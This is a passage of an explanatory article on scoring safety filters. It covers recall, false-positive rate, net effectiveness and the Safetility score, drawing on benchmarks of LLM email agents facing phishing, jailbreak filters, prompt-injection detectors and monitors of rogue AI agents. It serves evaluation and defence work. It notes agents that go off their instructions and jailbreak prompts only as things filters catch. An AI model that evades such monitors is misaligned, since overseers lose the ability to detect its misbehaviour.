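# Single-number scores for safety filters: how combining recall and false-positive rate can mislead

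## What a combined safety score measures and why people use one

A safety filter is a model or rule that decides whether to block a message, request, reply or action as harmful. Two rates describe how well it works. Recall is the share of harmful items it blocks, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it blocks. A combined score turns these rates into one number so that evaluators can rank filters. To do this, the score must weigh missed harmful items against wrongly blocked harmless ones, and in most published scores this weighting is implicit.

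### Four outcomes, three rates

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested language models as email agents. Each agent reads an incoming message and either goes ahead with its links or blocks the message, with no human checking. The harmful messages are phishing emails, which try to steal a password or plant malware. The harmless ones include receipts, shipping notices and calendar invitations.

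A chatbot filter does the same job on messages between a user and a model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. It describes a filter that reads the user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's reply before it reaches the user. If the filter blocks either one, the user sees a stock refusal.

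Either way, every item ends in one of four cells. Take an invented filter and run it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items:

| | Harmful items (1,000) | Harmless items (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 900 | 50 |
| Filter lets through | 100 | 950 |

Recall, from the first column, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The FPR, from the second column, is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Precision, the share of blocked items that are harmful, is 900 out of 950 in the top row, or 94.7%.

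Instead of recall, many papers report the share of attacks the filter misses, under names such as bypass rate, false negative rate or pass guardrail rate. Subtracting this share from 100% gives recall. Attack success rate is different because it counts only the attacks that get past the filter and also draw a harmful answer from the model behind it. When Wang and colleagues put the filter Llama Guard in front of the model Llama-3-8B, the filter let through 70.4% of attacks on average, but the attack success rate was 22.7%, compared with 23.7% without a filter. Subtracting the 22.7% from 100% would give about 77%, far above Llama Guard's actual recall of about 30%.

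Half of the items in the table are harmful, but real traffic is mostly harmless. The share of harmful items among everything the filter checks is the base rate. If the same filter checks 100,000 items with a base rate of 1%, it still catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones, but it also blocks 5% of the 99,000 harmless ones, or 4,950. Precision drops to 900 out of 5,850, or 15.4%, so more than five in six blocked items are harmless.

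The filter is the same as before. Recall and FPR each come from a single column, so the relative size of the columns cannot move them. Precision mixes the columns. Writing b for the base rate:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + FPR × (1 − b))

Any score that uses precision also depends on the base rate. The invented filter's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 92.3% on the balanced set to 26.3% at the 1% base rate.

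Real detectors behave the same way. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) covers detectors of prompt injection, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text a model will read. The precision of its best fine-tuned detector falls from 0.893 when one item in ten is an attack to 0.431 at one in a hundred and 0.070 at one in a thousand. A lower FPR raises precision considerably, but precision can still be low when attacks are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a worked example of a defence with 90% recall and a 1% FPR, a fifth of the invented filter's. At a 1% base rate, it stops 900 of 1,000 attacks and interferes with 990 harmless interactions, so its precision is 47.6%.

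### One filter, many pairs of values

Most filters compute a suspicion score for each item and block those that score above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful items but also more harmless ones, so recall and FPR rise together.

A recent classifier for chatbot conversations shows how much recall and the false-positive rate can change with the threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives each user request 14 scores, one per category of harm, and flags the request if the highest score reaches the threshold. It flags logged conversations for human review rather than blocking them, but the arithmetic is the same. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flags 11.6% of safe requests, and its published F1 implies a recall of about 91%. When the threshold is raised so that it flags at most 10% of safe requests, it catches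 88.6% of harmful ones. At a 5% limit, it catches 78.6%. On the paper's test set, moving from the 10% limit to the 5% limit flags roughly 86 fewer safe requests but misses 148 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the harmful requests are and how many reviewers the team has.

Plotting recall against FPR as the threshold changes gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts where the filter blocks nothing and both rates are zero, and ends where it blocks everything and both are 100%. Random blocking gives a diagonal line between these two points, while a useful filter's curve bends above it, towards high recall at low FPR. A published pair of recall and FPR values is one point on this curve, determined by the chosen threshold.

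The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly drawn harmless one. People can report it without choosing a threshold, but because it ignores both the threshold and the base rate, it is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of items are attacks and the threshold aims at 80% recall, its precision is only 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

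A language model used as a filter writes a verdict such as "unsafe", which amounts to a fixed threshold and hides the filter's curve. *TWGuard* (2026) recovers a score from such a model by reading the probability of the first token of its answer. Ovalle and colleagues did much the same for the models they compared with their own, and found that the probabilities from reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1. A team that wants fewer false positives from a reasoning model therefore has little room to adjust, because a threshold strict enough to remove them also removes many true positives.

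### Why evaluators want one number

Many evaluations report recall as their only number. Wang and colleagues found that tests of chatbot filters focus on how well the filters stop attacks and often overlook the harmless prompts they block. Some test sets contain no harmless prompts, so they cannot be used to calculate an FPR. For example, all 239 of the HarmBench requests that Ovalle and colleagues used are harmful.

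Recall alone is not enough to judge a filter, because a filter can raise it by blocking more of everything. Litvak notes that an agent that blocks every email has 100% recall and a 100% false-positive rate, and provides no security value. *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors for AI agents that go off their instructions, includes a monitor close to that extreme. StaticGuard, a pattern-matching monitor, catches 86% of the rogue runs but also flags 78% of the harmless ones. Because only 8.1% of the runs in the test set are rogue, 91% of its alerts are false.

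An evaluator needs both recall and false-positive rate, but the two rates don't always give the ranking a leaderboard needs, because one filter can have better recall and a worse false-positive rate than another. *RePolicy* (2026) ranks filters for AI agents by a single "Overall" score, the mean of their F1 scores on six test sets, each weighted equally regardless of its size or its share of unsafe items.

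A single number is even more necessary for tuning, since people comparing many variants have to choose which one to keep. Ovalle and colleagues chose how many layers of their parent model to retain by fitting a simple classifier at each layer and comparing the area under the part of the ROC curve below 10% FPR. Layer 18 scored 0.770 on requests and the final layer, the 32nd, scored 0.696, so they cut the last 14 layers. They based a large design decision on this one figure. The figure is fairly sensible because it ignores false-positive rates at which nobody would run the filter.

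A combined score helps people decide what to release. Litvak ran 11 models, each with 10 system prompts (the standing instructions that set up an agent), and judged which combinations were fit for use with a combined score called Safetility, which falls steeply as a filter's false-positive rate passes 10%. Of the 110 combinations, 4 remained attractive. A manager can act on that count far more easily than on 110 pairs of percentages.

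### The price inside the number

The best monitor in *StepShield* has 95.4% recall and 5.6% FPR, so it beats StaticGuard on both rates, and any reasonable score will rank it higher. Comparing filters is harder when one has higher recall and the other has a lower FPR, because the score must then weigh missed detections against false positives.

The invented filter has 90% recall and 5% FPR, and a stricter one might have 95% and 12%. On the balanced test set, the stricter filter misses 50 fewer harmful items but wrongly blocks 70 more harmless ones. It is better only if missing one harmful item is worse than wrongly blocking 1.4 harmless ones, so any score that ranks the two filters implies a judgment about the relative harm of the two errors. A score's implied exchange rate is the number of wrongly blocked items it counts as equal to one missed harmful item. The tradeoff also depends on the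 base rate. Among 100,000 items of which 1% are harmful, the stricter filter still misses 50 fewer harmful items, but it wrongly blocks 6,930 more harmless ones, or about 139 for each miss it prevents.

The results of Ovalle and colleagues show what a reader loses when the price stays out of sight. These are their figures for requests:

| Model | F1 at default setting | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 10% FPR |
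|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 66.1% | 84.4% |

Iris Content Guard and DeepSeek have nearly the same F1, and they perform about equally well for a team that can accept a 10% false-positive rate (FPR). If the team can accept only 5%, DeepSeek catches 32 percentage points less than Iris Content Guard. Iris Content Guard ranks first in this comparison whatever the FPR limit, but at 5% the three general-purpose models below it rank in the reverse of their F1 order.

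Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, argue that the only sound metric is a weighted sum of the four cells of the confusion matrix, with weights taken from the problem at hand. They give the example of a factory that must sort electronic parts into long-lasting and short-lived ones. Classifier B scores higher than classifier A on accuracy (0.75 to 0.62), F1 (0.77 to 0.59) and most other common measures, but in use A earns 3.5 units of money per part and B loses 3.5. Putting a short-lived part into a device that needs a long-lasting one costs 335 units, and B makes this mistake on 18% of parts, compared with 15% for A. The example is invented and its costs are deliberately lopsided, but it is relevant to safety filters because one kind of filter error is often much worse than the other.

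Published evaluations seldom state how they weigh misses against false alarms. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, was the most common measure at two of them, and AUROC was the most common at the third, a health-care conference. They also prove that accuracy is the special case in which both kinds of error are equally harmful. Among work on safety filters, *TRACE* (2026) presents a high F1 as a sign that a filter blocks unsafe content while letting safe content pass, but does not state how much one matters relative to the other. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues more broadly that common metrics carry assumptions about the harm from each error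 that fit few real decisions, since a miss is often much worse than a false alarm.

The harm from each kind of error is hard to estimate. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) points out that a clinician and a patient would weigh the errors of a diagnostic test differently, and suggests that evaluators who weigh both errors equally should at least include the sentence "this evaluation treats false alarms and missed detections as equally costly". Few readers would accept that sentence in a report on a filter for, say, requests about biological weapons, but they don't comment on the same assumption when it is part of a formula.

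### Goodhart's law and two kinds of fault

A score can also become less reliable through use. In 1971 the Bank of England moved away from direct limits on lending, partly because its economists had found a stable relation between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. For the broad measure of money, the relation broke down within a couple of years. Charles Goodhart, a Bank economist who had helped to estimate it, remarked half-jokingly in a 1975 paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

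A score can mislead because its formula is flawed from the start or because people tune their systems to it. People often invoke Goodhart's law for both faults, but it describes only the second, and the two have different remedies. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found an example of the first in R-Judge, a test in which a model labels records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time earns an F1 of 0.690, ahead of five real models that scored between 0.30 and 0.57. Nobody had tuned anything to F1 there; the result follows from the formula and can be calculated by hand. Two other scores avoid this particular fault. A filter that blocks everything gets zero on net effectiveness, which is recall minus false-positive rate, and almost zero on Safetility. Their faults lie in what they reward between the extremes of blocking everything and blocking nothing.

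Other scores are fair guides until people optimise for them. Litvak rewrote the email agents' instructions over three rounds, and on the model Gemini 3 Flash, recall rose from about 60% to 88% while FPR fell from 10% to 0.7%. The gain came largely from telling the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the links. Only 16 of the 1,000 legitimate emails in the test set had mismatched domains. Litvak then tried 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, such as a colleague's message linking to a shared document. Under the domain-matching prompt, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them, compared with an FPR of 3.8% on the original test set. Checking the score's formula would not have revealed this problem, because the formula was not at fault. Under the same prompt, the models blocked 54% of the 16 mismatched emails in the original test set, but there were so few that this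 added less than one percentage point to the overall FPR.

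## Scoring by recall minus false-positive rate

The simplest combined score is recall minus FPR, which Litvak calls "net effectiveness" and uses as the main score for comparing email agents. The invented filter with 90% recall and a 5% FPR scores +85, and the stricter one, with 95% recall and a 12% FPR, scores +83. A perfect filter scores +100, a filter that gets every item wrong scores −100, and a trivial filter scores zero on average.

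On the ROC plot, a filter's score is its height above the diagonal, which represents random blocking. Filters with equal scores lie on a line parallel to that diagonal, along which each extra point of recall comes with one extra point of FPR. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a textbook chapter on medical testing, compares two tests that are equivalent to a filter with 90% recall and a 30% FPR and one with 70% recall and a 10% FPR, both of which score +60.

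Some evaluations instead report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items let through. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, shows that this average equals (recall − FPR + 1)/2. Balanced accuracy therefore ranks filters in the same order as net effectiveness and has the same strengths and faults.

### From tornado forecasts to email agents

The formula dates from 1884. In July of that year John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into one table:

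| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time.

The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce offered a better measure that November, in a short paper called *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Peirce imagined a forecaster who on a fraction i of occasions knows the answer for certain and on the rest guesses. If the guesses are "tornado" with probability q, the two rates are:

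recall = i + (1 − i) × q

FPR = (1 − i) × q

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves i, so recall minus FPR is the share of occasions on which an infallible forecaster would have to replace a guesser to match the record. Finley's recall was 54.9% and his FPR was 2.6%, so i is 52.3%. Someone who knew the answer 52.3% of the time, and called a tornado at random on about one in 18 of the remaining occasions, would have the same record.

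Peirce's paper also gives a separate formula for the average profit from a forecast, which Murphy thinks may be the first analysis of what weather forecasts are worth in money. Peirce measured how much a forecaster knows separately from how much good the forecasts do. People who choose a filter by net effectiveness use the first kind of measure to judge how much good the filter will do.

Others later arrived at the same formula in different ways. In *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, Youden (1950) wanted an objective way to compare medical tests, none of which separates the sick from the healthy without error. Youden's index adds sensitivity, the medical name for recall, to specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears, and subtracts 1. Specificity is 1 − FPR, so the index equals recall minus FPR. Weather forecasters call the formula the Hanssen–Kuipers score, after a 1965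 paper, or the true skill statistic. Flueck gave it the latter name in 1987 and noted in a footnote that Peirce had proposed it first. Murphy adds that Kuipers's original version differed slightly because it took its allowance for chance from historical weather records. Powers calls the formula informedness and describes it as the probability that a prediction rests on information rather than chance.

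### The PhishNChips benchmark

Litvak's benchmark, PhishNChips, contains 2,000 synthetic emails, half phishing and half legitimate. Each phishing email contains a real malicious link from PhishTank or OpenPhish, two public feeds of phishing sites. Litvak favoured links on hosts that a language model is likely to trust, such as Google Docs or GitHub Pages. The model Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text around each link. In 73 of the phishing emails, the sender's address and the link share a domain, as they would if the attacker had registered it for the attack.

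The legitimate emails fall into eight everyday categories, and none of them uses urgent language or asks for a password. To check that they were plausible, Litvak counted how many the tested models approved. At least 6 of the 11 models approved 98.7% of them under at least one of the core prompts. The test is weak because a model had to approve an email only once in six tries.

The 11 models were fast, cheap ones that a company might have run on every incoming email in March 2026:

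- Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google
- GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic
- Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235B, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.2

Litvak deliberately left out slower reasoning models, so the results don't show what the strongest models could do then or can do now. The results are still useful for studying scores because the filters range from very lax to very strict.

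Each model judged all 2,000 emails under each of 10 system prompts, for a total of 220,000 verdicts across all models. Most models nearly always replied in a form that Litvak's program could read, but Llama 4 Scout did so only 79.8% of the time. Two of the other tested models helped settle the unclear replies.

Six of the prompts form a core set that runs from cautious to permissive. The baseline prompt is a bare task instruction. The efficiency-first prompt casts the agent as an executive assistant whose main concern is to avoid delays. Litvak wrote the other four prompts later, to make the models attend to particular features of the emails. These are the core results, averaged over the 11 models:

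| System prompt | Recall | FPR | Net effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 70% | 30% | +40 |
| Security-first | 93% | 57% | +36 |
| Baseline | 57% | 23% | +34 |
| Trust-context | 63% | 32% | +31 |
| Helpful | 60% | 36% | +25 |
| Efficiency-first | 45% | 26% | +19 |

(The helpful prompt's score is one point off because of rounding.)

Changing only the wording of the prompt moved average recall from 45% to 93%. GPT-4o-mini varied far more, letting through under 1% of phishing emails under one core prompt and 97% under another. In a separate test on the two Gemini models, Litvak found that security-minded wording raised recall by 32 and 37 points when placed in the system prompt, but by only 1 and 11 points when placed in the request that came with each email. Those figures cover recall only, so they don't show how much of the gain came from blocking more email of every kind.

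The balanced prompt beats the trust-context and helpful prompts on both recall and FPR, and the baseline prompt beats the efficiency-first prompt on both, so those parts of the ranking are uncontroversial. Among the top three, recall and FPR both rise from baseline to balanced to security-first, so the best prompt depends on how many wrongly blocked emails are as bad as one missed phishing email.

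### The implied exchange rate

Net effectiveness has a definite answer to that question, although the formula contains no visible weights. Suppose a filter checks N items with base rate b, misses M harmful ones and wrongly blocks W harmless ones. Then:

recall = 1 − M / (N × b)

FPR = W / (N × (1 − b))

Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives:

N × b × (1 − net effectiveness) = M + W × b / (1 − b)

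The left side falls as the score rises. So to rank filters by net effectiveness is to rank them by the total on the right, lowest first, and in that total one wrongly blocked item counts as b/(1 − b) of a miss. Turned round, one miss counts as (1 − b)/b wrongly blocked items:

| Base rate | Wrongly blocked items that equal one miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

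A team that knows how much harm each kind of error does can calculate any filter's expected harm. Net effectiveness is guaranteed to rank filters in the same order as expected harm only if one miss is as bad as (1 − b)/b wrongly blocked items. The same condition applies when a team uses the score to choose a decision threshold.

Smits (2010) derived this result for medical tests in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. When 25% of the people tested have the disease, one missed patient lowers the index as much as three false positives. At 75%, one false positive lowers it as much as three missed patients. Smits shows that Youden's statement that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives" is true only when exactly half the people tested have the disease.

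The misreading is easy to make because it is correct for rates, where one point of recall always cancels one point of FPR. But at a 1% base rate, a point of FPR contains 99 times as many items as a point of recall. The mistake has persisted. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* recommends the index when the two errors are similarly serious, without any condition on how common the disease is.

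Powers's account of informedness explains the number 99. Powers imagines a gambler who bets on every prediction at fair odds, so that pure guessing earns nothing in the long run. Fair odds on a 1% event are 99 to 1. If the gambler stakes one unit on each of a filter's verdicts, they win 99 units for every phishing email caught, lose one for every legitimate email blocked or phishing email missed, and win about a hundredth of a unit for every legitimate email let through. For 10,000 emails at a 1% base rate and the average rates of the security-first prompt, the winnings are 93 × 99 − 5,643 − 7 + 43, or 3,600 units. That is 0.36 per email, which matches the score of +36. The exchange rate in net effectiveness is therefore the odds against an item being harmful. It reflects how rare harmful items are and has no connection with how much damage a phishing email or a lost invoice does.

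Powers describes the formula as insensitive to costs and to the mix of harmful and harmless items. The word "insensitive" would mislead someone who relied on it to choose a filter.

### Two comparisons at a 1% base rate

The formula fixes a price whether or not anyone has chosen it, and real numbers show how high that price can be. Take 10,000 emails of which 1% are phishing, so 100 phishing and 9,900 legitimate. The prompt figures below are averages over the 11 models, and the model figures are averages over the six core prompts:

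| | Net effectiveness | Phishing emails caught | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-first prompt | +36 | 93 | 5,643 |
| Baseline prompt | +34 | 57 | 2,277 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +47.7 | 57.5 | 970 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +47.1 | 72.2 | 2,475 |

The security-first prompt catches 36 more phishing emails than the baseline prompt and blocks 3,366 more legitimate ones, or about 94 for each extra catch. It outranks the baseline because that is just under the implied exchange rate of 99. The score puts this prompt second of six, even though it blocks more than half of legitimate email. I suspect most administrators would say that an office losing that much email would switch the agent off within a day.

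The balanced prompt, which ranks first, catches 70 phishing emails and wrongly blocks 2,970 legitimate ones. Compared with the baseline, it wrongly blocks about 53 more emails for each extra phishing email it catches. Switching from balanced to security-first wrongly blocks about 116 more for each extra phishing email caught. The balanced prompt is therefore the best of the three for a team that would accept between 53 and 116 wrongly blocked emails to stop one more phishing email. A team with a lower limit should choose the baseline, and a team with a higher limit should choose security-first.

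Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by only 0.6 points in net effectiveness, but which is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a phishing email than to block a legitimate one. Per 10,000 emails, Grok catches about 15 more phishing emails and blocks about 1,505 more legitimate ones, or 102 for each extra catch. The two differences almost cancel in the score because it treats one missed phishing email as equal to 99 blocked legitimate ones. If a miss is instead as bad as 50 blocked legitimate emails, Grok's errors are equivalent to blocking 3,865 legitimate emails and Gemini's to blocking 3,095, so Gemini is clearly better. At 500 to one, Grok is clearly better, with a total of 16,375 against Gemini's 22,220. A tie on net effectiveness therefore doesn't justify picking either model at random.

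### The objection from rare events

In 1990 the meteorologists Doswell, Davies-Jones and Keller raised a related objection. They argued that when events are rare, the true skill statistic approaches recall and so rewards over-forecasting, which means issuing far more warnings than there are events. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, shows the effect on Finley's data. Correct forecasts of "no tornado" outnumber everything else in the table, so the FPR stays close to zero whatever the quality of the warnings. Of Finley's 100 tornado warnings, 72 were false, but they take only 2.6 points off the score because there were 2,752 occasions without a tornado.

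Suppose Finley had issued 500 more warnings and caught 10 more tornadoes. Recall would rise from 54.9% to 74.5% and the FPR from 2.6% to 20.4%, so the score would rise from 52.3 to 54.1. But the share of warnings that came true would drop from 28% to about 6%. On these data, catching one more tornado raises the score even if it brings 53 more false alarms.

M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who proposed a rival measure, made this complaint in 1885, soon after Peirce introduced the formula. He wrote that Peirce's method "attaches very little importance to the proportion of predictions fulfilled", which corresponds to a filter's precision. Ebert and Milne (2022) quote the remark in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, though they side with Peirce.

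Net effectiveness is close to recall only when the FPR is low, as it is for most filters that a company would seriously consider. The rarity of harmful messages alone does not bring the two close, because the base rate does not affect FPR. The security-first prompt loses 57 points for its false positives at any base rate. Suppose one filter has 90% recall and a 0.5% FPR, and another has 92% recall and a 2% FPR. The second scores higher, at +90 against +89.5. Among 100,000 messages of which 0.1% are harmful, it catches 2 more harmful messages and blocks about 1,500 more harmless ones.

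### The case for the score

Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's formula is the only adequate skill score in the literature for events that are both rare and severe, such as avalanches. One of their requirements is that a score must separate skill from luck, which the percentage of correct forecasts fails to do. Another, based on what a forecast is for, is that a score should have a clear direction. They illustrate this with a shopping list. If a shopper comes home with the wrong goods, the mistake is in the shopping, but if a detective's record of the purchases is wrong, the mistake is in the record. Recall and FPR both start from what happened and check the forecast against it, whereas Doolittle's rival measure multiplies a score of this kind by one that starts from the forecasts.

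They also point out that a missed disaster is usually much worse than a false alarm, so some over-forecasting is reasonable. Forecasting guidance from CAWCR likewise accepts deliberate over-forecasting where a miss would be very damaging. This is a good reason to weigh misses more heavily than false alarms, but not to use (1 − b)/b as the weight. Accepting fifty-four false alarms to avoid one missed tornado might be reasonable, but that depends on how much harm each does, which nobody can learn from how often tornadoes occur.

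Smits describes a setting where it makes sense to give misses more weight when positives are rare. When a disease is rare, a health service uses a cheap screening test, and a positive result means only a visit to a doctor. False positives then do little harm, so a heavy weight on misses is reasonable. When most patients are ill, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure, so false positives matter more. A filter that flags rare messages for human review resembles the screening test, but Litvak's email agents do not, because they block without human review.

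Outside such settings, it is hard to justify changing the weight of a miss relative to a false positive whenever prevalence changes. Smits gives the example of an oncologist who tests men and women for lung cancer. The disease is more common in men, so under this score a missed cancer counts for less in a man, but it is hard to believe that the oncologist thinks it matters less. Similarly, if a company moves a filter from a channel where 1% of messages are harmful to one where 0.1% are, a missed harmful message goes from counting as much as 99 false positives to counting as much as 999, though the harm it does may not have changed.

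The best practical argument for net effectiveness is that it does not depend on the class balance of the test set. Powers wants this property because the population, not the experimenter, determines the share of positive cases. It matters a lot for published tests of safety filters, whose makers mix harmful and harmless items in whatever proportion is convenient. The invented filter scores +85 both on the balanced set and at a 1% base rate, while its F1 drops steeply. Two teams with differently balanced test sets can compare their net effectiveness directly, as long as the items are of similar difficulty. But the score can stay the same when harmful items become rarer only because each of them then counts for more, which changes the weight of a missed harmful item relative to a false positive.

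Litvak insists that evaluators always report recall and FPR together, and does not offer the score as a replacement for them. The German climatologist Wladimir Köppen went further in 1893. According to Murphy, he called Peirce's measure ingenious but one-sided, doubted that any single number could express a forecast's worth, and recommended publishing the full table of forecasts and outcomes.

Two more of Litvak's models have nearly the same score but make very different errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores +26.8, catching 96.9% of phishing emails and blocking 70.2% of legitimate ones. Mistral Small 3.2 scores +27.1, catching 46.4% of phishing emails and blocking 19.2% of legitimate ones. Printing both rates beside the score lets a reader see the difference, but a leaderboard sorted by net effectiveness would still list the two models next to each other, and a program that picks the highest-scoring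 prompt doesn't use the separate rates.

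## Scoring with a steep penalty on false positives

Under the balanced prompt, GPT-5.2 catches 81.5% of phishing emails and blocks 22.2% of legitimate ones. Its net effectiveness (recall minus FPR) is +59.3, higher than the average of any of the 11 models over the core prompts. Litvak still considers this combination unusable because the agent blocks about one in five legitimate emails. Simple subtraction can't reflect that judgment because it gives every percentage point of FPR the same weight.

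Litvak therefore added Safetility, a score in which a high FPR ruins the result whatever the recall:

Safetility = recall² / (1 + (FPR/τ)⁵), with τ = 10%

GPT-5.2 with the balanced prompt gets 1.2%. Litvak uses the score to find which configurations (pairs of a model and a system prompt) a company could deploy.

### The parts of the formula

Squaring recall widens the gaps between the better filters. Recalls of 90% and 99% become 81% and 98%. Squaring also makes each further catch worth more than the one before. Out of 100 phishing emails, catching the 51st adds 1.0 point to the squared recall and catching the 96th adds 1.9, though the two emails might do the same damage.

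The rest of the formula is a Hill function, an S-shaped curve that pharmacologists use to relate the dose of a drug to its effect. Here the FPR takes the place of the dose. The tolerance level τ fixes where the curve drops: when the FPR equals τ, the denominator is 2 and the score halves. The exponent fixes how sharply it drops. With an exponent of 1, an FPR of 5% would take a third off the score and an FPR of 20% would take off two thirds. With Litvak's exponent of 5, the drop looks like this:

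| FPR | Share of the score that remains | Safetility at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 81.0% |
| 2% | 99.97% | 81.0% |
| 5% | 97.0% | 78.5% |
| 8% | 75.3% | 61.0% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| 15% | 11.6% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

The penalty is deliberately steep. Litvak argues that in email security, false positives are "a hard operational boundary" rather than something to trade off against recall.

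The best and one of the worst configurations in the benchmark use the same system prompt, which Litvak calls trap-aggressive. It tells the model to block an email if there is any uncertainty about how the sender relates to the link. With this prompt, Grok 4.1 Fast catches 96.7% of phishing emails and blocks 5.0% of legitimate ones. Dividing its squared recall of 0.935 by its denominator of 1.031 gives a Safetility of 90.7%, the highest of all 110 configurations. DeepSeek v3.2 catches 99.8% of phishing emails with the same prompt but blocks 89.7% of legitimate ones, so its Safetility rounds to 0.00%.

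### Cheap false positives below the tolerance level

Raising the FPR from 0% to 5% lowers the score by only 3%. A filter can offset that with a 1.5% relative increase in recall, for example from 90% to 91.4%.

If 1% of 10,000 emails are phishing, the top-scoring Grok configuration, with an FPR of 5%, catches 97 phishing emails and blocks 495 legitimate ones, a precision of about 16%. GPT-5.2 with the trap-sender-match prompt comes second, with a Safetility of 87.2%. It catches 93.4% of phishing emails at an FPR of 2.0%, which means 93 caught and 198 legitimate emails blocked in the same 10,000. For each additional phishing email it catches, Grok blocks about 90 more legitimate ones, yet Safetility, which was designed to guard against over-blocking, still ranks it first.

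A little calculus gives the exchange rate at any point on the curve. Write x for FPR/τ. For small changes, the recall (in percentage points) that makes up for one more point of FPR is:

(5 × recall) / (2 × FPR) × x⁵ / (1 + x⁵)

For a filter with 90% recall, facing mail of which 1% is phishing, this works out as follows:

| FPR | Points of recall that offset one point of FPR | Wrongly blocked emails that equal one miss |
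|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 2,750 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 73 |
| 8% | 6.9 | 14 |
| 10% | 11.3 | 9 |
| 15% | 13.3 | 7 |
| 20% | 10.9 | 9 |

Net effectiveness has a constant rate of 99 in the last column. Safetility's rate matches it at an FPR of about 4.6%, and below that Safetility is more lenient. Most filters that a company might use lie in that lenient range. Safetility's rate is 2,750 blocked emails per phishing email stopped at an FPR of 2%, but only 9 at an FPR of 10%, and it is hard to think of an office that would accept both rates.

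Raising the exponent makes the score drop more sharply at τ but flattens the curve before it, so a formula that looks stricter penalizes moderate over-blocking less. With an exponent of 3 instead of 5, GPT-5.2 would lead Grok by 86.5% to 83.1%. Litvak explains why the penalty should be steep, but that argument doesn't determine whether the exponent should be 3 or 5, and which model ranks first depends on that choice.

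### Is 10% a realistic tolerance?

Commercial email filters provide a comparison for Litvak's tolerance level. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports how 11 of them performed when the testing company Virus Bulletin ran them on live mail for 16 days in May 2026. Nine let through all 1,177 legitimate emails, not counting a separate set of 53 newsletters. The other two, both versions of a filter called Rspamd, blocked 0.17% and 3.31%. Having no false positives among 1,177 emails is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.25%, which is still only a fortieth of Litvak's level.

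These filters had information that Litvak's agents lacked, such as the sender's network address. Their task was also partly easier, because only 11,004 of the 97,781 spam emails linked to a phishing or malware site. Their catch rates are therefore not a suitable standard for a language model that reads only the text. The share of legitimate mail that customers will tolerate losing should apply better to such a model, and it is far below 10%.

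Virus Bulletin's combined score is the catch rate minus five times the FPR, with each newsletter counting as a fifth of an ordinary email. A product needs 98 to pass, so even one that catches all spam fails if its FPR exceeds 0.4%. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) subtracted only three times the FPR and set the pass mark at 96, so a product that caught all spam could pass with an FPR of up to 1.3%. On the 2026 formula, Grok's best configuration would score 71.7 and GPT-5.2's would score 83.4. Both would fail, with GPT-5.2 ahead of Grok, the reverse of their order on Safetility.

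The agents in Litvak's test act without human checking. A mistaken block is therefore at least as serious there as in an ordinary spam filter, where the user can usually look through a junk folder, and this makes 10% harder to defend.

### Changing the tolerance level

The effect of τ is easy to test, since Litvak publishes the recall and FPR of the leading configurations. The table recomputes Safetility for the top four and for a more cautious configuration of Gemini 3 Flash:

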